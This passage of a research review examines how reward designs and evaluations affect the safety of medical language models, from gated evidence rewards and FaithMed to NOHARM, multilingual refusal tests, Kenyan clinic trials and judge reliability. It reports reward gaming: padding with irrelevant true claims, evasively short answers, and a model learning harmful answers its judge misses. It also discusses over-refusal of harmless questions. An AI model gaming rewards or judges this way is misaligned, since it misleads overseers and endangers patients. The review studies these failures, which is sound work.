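General-purpose factuality rewards have led models both to pad their answers and to say too little. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision produced true statements that had little to do with the question, and adding a relevance term reduced the problem. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model avoided errors by giving very short or uninformative answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya,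 Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five such methods, with less computation than the original teams had used, and found that the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* still rose with the number of irrelevant true claims, even with its relevance term. Because that reward increases with extra supported claims and the gated medical reward doesn't, the medical one seems more likely to encourage short summaries than padded ones.

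An answer can also pass the gate while omitting a caveat. For example, a model can cite a guideline for giving antiplatelet drugs in a coronary emergency and leave out the danger to a patient with a torn aorta, because the guideline still supports the claim. In one published example, the gated model responds to a 45-year-old man whose chest tightness gets worse when he breathes deeply. The answer cites a source for almost every medical statement. It lists a clot in the lung and a collapsed lung among the dangerous causes, but not a torn aorta, and it doesn't directly advise him to go to an emergency department until the fourth of five paragraphs. A physician gave the answer full marks for safety, which may be reasonable, but the gate can't detect a missing diagnosis or late advice.

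The gate also treats all sources alike, so a claim can be supported by a current guideline or by the abstract of a weak or outdated study. The relevance term measures only how closely a passage matches the search, and since the policy writes its own searches, it can look for passages that favor a diagnosis it has already chosen.

### The HealthBench Safety scores

Chen and colleagues also graded the models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' checklists described earlier. The Safety score was 50.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 51.3 with the outcome reward and 64.5 with the gated reward. GPT-4o scored 61.5 with the same search tools. The gated model scored 13.2 points higher than the outcome-trained one (confidence interval 10.5 to 15.9), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The outcome reward raised the HealthBench accuracy score by 9.5 points but barely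 changed Safety.

It is less clear what this Safety score measures, because Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 apply their own rubric instead of HealthBench's official scoring. The rubric covers correctness, relevance, factual support, consistency and overclaiming but has no item for safety. If the score mostly reflects cautious, well-sourced statements, it overlaps with what the reward trained the model to do. Three physicians separately rated the safety of answers to 200 exam questions, but the paper gives their average ratings only for the use of evidence (4.32 out of 5 with the gate and 2.87 with the outcome reward).

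The work is a preprint from August 2026, and the 14-billion-parameter replication left out the Safety comparison. The scores are encouraging, but these limitations make them weaker evidence than the citation results.

### FaithMed

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, a preprint from July 2026, reward the use of evidence without a gate. Clinicians helped design 15 yes-or-no criteria for asking a clear question, finding evidence, judging it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. A Gemini model checks each step of the search against the relevant criteria, whereas Med-PRM judges whether a step is correct. The update then uses

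outcome advantage + 0.05 × step advantage

The step advantage compares a step with others that followed similar search results. Its weight is so small that a well-sourced wrong answer should almost never outrank a right one in the same group, which avoids the problem in the case of the man with the torn aorta. The criteria probably matter most when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, because the outcome advantage is then zero.

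The table gives average accuracy across seven sets of medical questions, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen model:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome reward | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Outcome reward and step criteria | 47.8 | 61.2 |
| Supervised, then outcome reward | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Supervised, then outcome reward and step criteria | 47.1 | 59.5 |

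The criteria added 5 to 7 points when training began with reinforcement learning, but only 1 to 2 points after supervised fine-tuning. MedAgent-R1 also began with supervised fine-tuning, and its gated reward added about half a point over the outcome reward. Both studies therefore show that rewarding the use of evidence need not reduce accuracy on exam questions.

FaithMed doesn't show whether outcome rewards increase unsupported claims, because it reports no evidence scores for a model trained on the outcome reward alone. Its trained model met more of the criteria for judging evidence than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model did (49% against 26%), and more of the criteria for applying it (41% against 23%). These scores apparently came from the same judge used in training. A newer Gemini model gave nearly the same averages, but its individual verdicts agreed only moderately with that judge's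 (a kappa of 0.52).

Some of the criteria cover faults that the gate does not detect. They require the model to point out conflicts between sources, prefer the more authoritative source and check that a passage applies to the patient. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. Another problem is that one criterion requires the model to name a tempting diagnosis, find the clue against it and switch to a better one. A model that recognized the torn aorta immediately would fail this criterion unless it pretended to have suspected a heart attack first.

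## How the safety of these models has been measured

Well-supported claims are only one of the things researchers have meant by a safer medical model. Others have counted harmful recommendations, missed emergencies, appropriate handovers to a doctor, or needless tests and refusals. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another:

| Measure | What a safe model does for the man with the torn aorta | What a reward for this measure alone could cause |
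|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations | Doesn't suggest antiplatelet drugs | The model recommends less, including treatment that patients need |
| Missed emergencies | Sends him to hospital immediately | More patients with sore muscles go to hospital |
| Supported claims | Cites the guideline on unequal pulses | The model leaves out true advice that it can't cite |
| Deferral | Hands his case to a doctor if the X-ray shows the wrong body part | Fewer patients get an answer |
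| Needless tests and refusals | Orders a CT scan without five other tests | The model skips a test that matters |

These trade-offs can sometimes be avoided. A model that gets better at recognizing torn aortas can miss fewer of them without sending more patients with sore muscles to hospital. But training can also make a model more likely to send patients to hospital whether or not they need it, which reduces missed cases but increases unnecessary referrals. An evaluation has to report both kinds of error to distinguish these changes.

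### Medical training and risky language

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, October 2026 preprint) tested whether extra medical training makes a model safer for patients. Three general models and three medical ones, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 200 real questions that patients had sent to an online health service.

Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) looked for six kinds of risky language:

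- instructions to start, stop or change a treatment;
- warnings against combining two drugs;
- doses;
- advice about how urgently to seek care;
- advice involving high-alert drugs such as insulin, which can do serious harm when misused;
- overconfident assertions, meaning medical claims without a hedge such as "may" or "possibly".

The judges rated severity from 0 to 5 by what could happen if the patient acted on the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. An answer's overall risk was its highest severity rating in any category.

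Average overall risk was nearly the same for all six models, between 1.24 and 1.43. The differences were in the kinds of risk. The table shows how each medical model's average severity differed from that of the general model in its pair:

| Medical model (general model) | Overconfident assertions | High-alert drugs | Urgency advice | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral (Mistral) | +0.195 | −0.154 | −0.155 | −0.083 |
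| OpenBioLLM (Phi-3.5-mini) | +0.255 | −0.086 | +0.028 | −0.169 |
| Med42 (Llama 3.1) | −0.093 | +0.020 | −0.020 | −0.125 |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM both went through continued pretraining, or further training on large amounts of medical text. Both made more overconfident assertions than their general counterparts, and the increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Med42, which was trained on clinical instructions, showed no such increase. Doshi suggests that the first two models picked up the confident style of biomedical writing.

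This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is tentative. The increases are small on a five-point scale, the judges agreed poorly about which assertions were overconfident, and no clinician had yet checked their ratings. OpenBioLLM is also built on Llama 3, so comparing it with Phi mixes the effect of medical training with that of a different base model. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) report in *CLINIC* that OpenBioLLM's developers also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so continued pretraining may not explain its style.

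Doshi also tested whether answers with riskier language lacked more of the necessary facts. For 50 of the questions, physicians had listed the facts that a good answer must contain. The correlation between an answer's risk score and the share of those facts it lacked was −0.065 (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.05). This suggests that completeness and risky language vary separately, although errors in either score would also have pushed the correlation towards zero. Doshi calls the share of missing facts a "hallucination rate" and reports that risky language is almost unrelated to factual accuracy, but an answer could include every required fact and still add an invented one.

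The risk score can also rate an answer as safer for leaving out urgency advice. Telling the man with chest pain to call an ambulance counts as urgency advice, and the closest example in the scoring instructions gives appropriate advice of this kind a severity of 2. An answer that doesn't mention urgency gets 0 in that category. BioMistral's lower score for urgency advice could therefore mean that it gave less false reassurance or fewer warnings to patients who needed them.

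The six models differ in training data, training method and sometimes base model, and Doshi did not compare different rewards. The study is therefore evidence about medical adaptation in general, not about reward design.

### Harm from what a model leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts omissions directly. The mid-2026 version of its benchmark has 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions from 1 to 9, with 4,249 actions rated in all. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one that scores 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. For the man with the torn aorta, leaving out the CT scan would be an omission, and giving him antiplatelet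 drugs would be a commission.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. By this measure, every system was safer than a policy of doing nothing, which would have made a severe error in 37% of cases. That policy would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that counted only harmful recommendations.

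The omission figures are probably somewhat high. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Longer answers may therefore score better simply because they mention more. Wu and colleagues found that penalising long answers hardly changed the ranking, but none of the systems appeared to have trained on the benchmark. A policy rewarded for naming everything on such a list could learn to bury urgent advice, as the policies trained on checklists did. The physicians rated only medical harm, not cost, so a needless but harmless test lowers a model's score very little.

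In a randomized study, 101 generalist physicians each worked through six of these cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but they often left out good recommendations from the model. Even with AI, they scored below many of the AI systems working alone. A safer model may therefore help patients less than one would expect from its score alone.

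Neither part of the study can show that a training reward caused a result, because the systems differ in far more than their rewards. But a developer could use the benchmark to compare two versions of one model trained with different rewards.

### Refusing too much or too little

Refusing a safe question also leaves a patient without advice. Ghosh and colleagues tested 13 models in 15 languages on harmless questions with alarming wording, such as a question about how to "kill cancer cells". They also used manipulative prompts to request harmful advice, and measured how often a model told to abstain when unsure did so instead of giving a wrong answer. These are the percentages for seven of the models, averaged over Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali:

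| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless questions refused | Abstained when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5 | 11.0 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4 | 9.0 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 90.7 |
| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 36.3 | 0.7 | 41.0 |
| UltraMedical (medical) | 34.8 | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| MMed-Llama (medical) | 36.2 | 1.6 | 42.0 |

The medical models almost never refused a harmless question, so they would score well on a test that measured only over-refusal. But they complied with nearly two thirds of the harmful requests and abstained much less often than the other models. The two Gemini models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini refused more than half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse more harmful requests without over-refusing more.

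Both Gemini models refused at most 0.5% of harmless questions in the eight languages with the most training data, including English, so the rate of unnecessary refusals depends heavily on language. GPT-4o wrote the questions and judged the refusals, which may have favored the smaller model from the same family. The models also differ in size, data and safety training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a reward.

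*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behavior less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while the other five models scored 1 or 2. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several "golden hour" scenarios, which are emergencies in which the first hour matters most. Most scenarios used a single response per model, so individual scores are rough, but they illustrate how an average could hide that a model handles emergencies well and fails people in other situations.

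### Studies in clinics

Benchmarks don't measure what happens when clinicians act on a model's advice. The largest studies in real clinics come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the medical record as the clinician fills it in and warns about possible errors. It uses GPT-4o with detailed instructions, without additional medical training.

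*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

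A later trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes more rigorously. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

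The quality of the records improved when clinicians used the tool, and experts were more likely to agree that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate (odds ratio 1.74). The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, so even a much better model might have changed outcomes only modestly.

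Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, studied feedback from a language model at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after receiving the feedback. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check for common conditions. Examining the patients gives a stronger standard than reviewing notes, because the notes may omit symptoms.

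All three studies compare care with and without a language model. None compares the same model trained with two different rewards, so we can't tell from them whether reward design caused any benefit or harm. MedAgent-R1's Safety score rose 13 points in a comparison of two rewards, but a language model assigned the score by grading written conversations, and no patients were involved.

Developers could use Penda's software to make that comparison without exposing patients to a new risk. Its *shadow mode* records the tool's warnings without showing them to the clinician. They could run two versions of a model, each trained with a different reward, on the same visits and have physicians compare the warnings. This would show which version gives better advice, but not whether clinicians would follow it.

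### How far a judge can stand in for a physician

Physicians are too expensive to grade every answer, so most evaluations use an automated grader. Wu and colleagues checked theirs against 1,410 labels from three physicians. Its average kappa with the physicians was 0.804, compared with an average of 0.784 between physicians. This is good agreement, but on a fairly narrow task. The grader only had to decide whether an answer contained a given action, because physicians had already decided how dangerous it would be to omit it.

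Judges do worse when they have to make the clinical judgment themselves. Agreement among Doshi's three judges, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.71 on the severity of advice about doses, but only 0.31 on overconfident assertions and 0.19 on high-alert drugs. Their agreement with physicians, which these figures don't measure, could be lower still. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes juries of language models as a cheaper alternative to physicians' annotations. Developers would need to check such a jury separately for each kind of harm.

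A judge can also get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits in Korom and colleagues' study, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 13%. For diagnostic errors, the reductions were 19% and 16%. GPT-4.1 and the model behind the tool both come from OpenAI, so the grader may have favored decisions that resembled its own, but this can't be confirmed from the study.

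High overall agreement can hide missed harm when harm is rare. Suppose physicians consider 20 of 1,000 answers harmful, and a judge flags 10 of them and no others. The judge agrees with the physicians on 99% of the answers and has a kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. But it missed half of the harmful answers. A safety evaluation should therefore report how many harmful answers the judge finds, as well as overall agreement.

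Training adds a further problem because it changes the answers the judge grades. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after training. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers before training, it reports a harm rate of 9%. If the model then learns to write harmful answers that the judge misses 45% of the time, the reported rate falls to 5.5%. The model appears much safer, although patients would face the same risk.

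Testing with a different judge can expose this, but only if that judge doesn't miss the same errors as the training judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a much smaller fall in appropriateness with a judge from the same family as the training judge than with an unrelated one. Wu and colleagues compared graders from several companies and found that the Claude and Gemini graders still rated OpenAI's models highest, so that ranking is unlikely to be simply a result of graders favoring their own company's models. Physicians should also check a sample of the model's answers after reinforcement learning, because a judge that agreed with physicians on the original model's answers may not agree with them on the trained model's.

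### How many cases a rare harm requires

Even a perfect judge can't find a rare failure in a small test. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of high-risk cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*:

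| High-risk cases with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect result on only two high-risk cases, as in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostics task, would be almost no evidence of safety. If testing found no misses among 300 heart attacks, that would be just enough to support the claim that a model misses fewer than 1%, the goal that Inoue and Minamino cite for emergency departments. Only 10 to 20% of patients with chest pain have a heart problem, so a developer would need at least 1,500 to 3,000 ordinary chest-pain patients to find 300 heart attacks, and probably more, since not every heart problem is a heart attack. If the judge catches only half of the misses, the same result would support only the claim that the model misses fewer than about 2%.

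Rewording existing test cases provides less information than adding new ones. The NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases and ten variants of each, for a total of 1,100 versions. But a model that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula for clustered data, the 1,100 versions provide about as much information as 115 to 185 separate cases. Wu and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals.

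Comparing two rewards takes far more cases than showing that one model rarely misses emergencies. Suppose a model trained with one reward misses 2% of emergencies and a model trained with the other misses 1%. If the models are tested on different patients, each needs about 2,300 emergencies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 70,000 cases per model if one case in 30 is an emergency, as in Murphy and Saenz's test. A developer can reduce this number by selecting emergencies and testing both models on the same ones, which is possible in a benchmark but much harder in a clinic.

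In the Penda trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died, too few to determine whether the tool affected either outcome. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial comparing models trained with two different rewards might need even more, because the difference between two versions of the same model is probably smaller than the difference between having a tool and having none.
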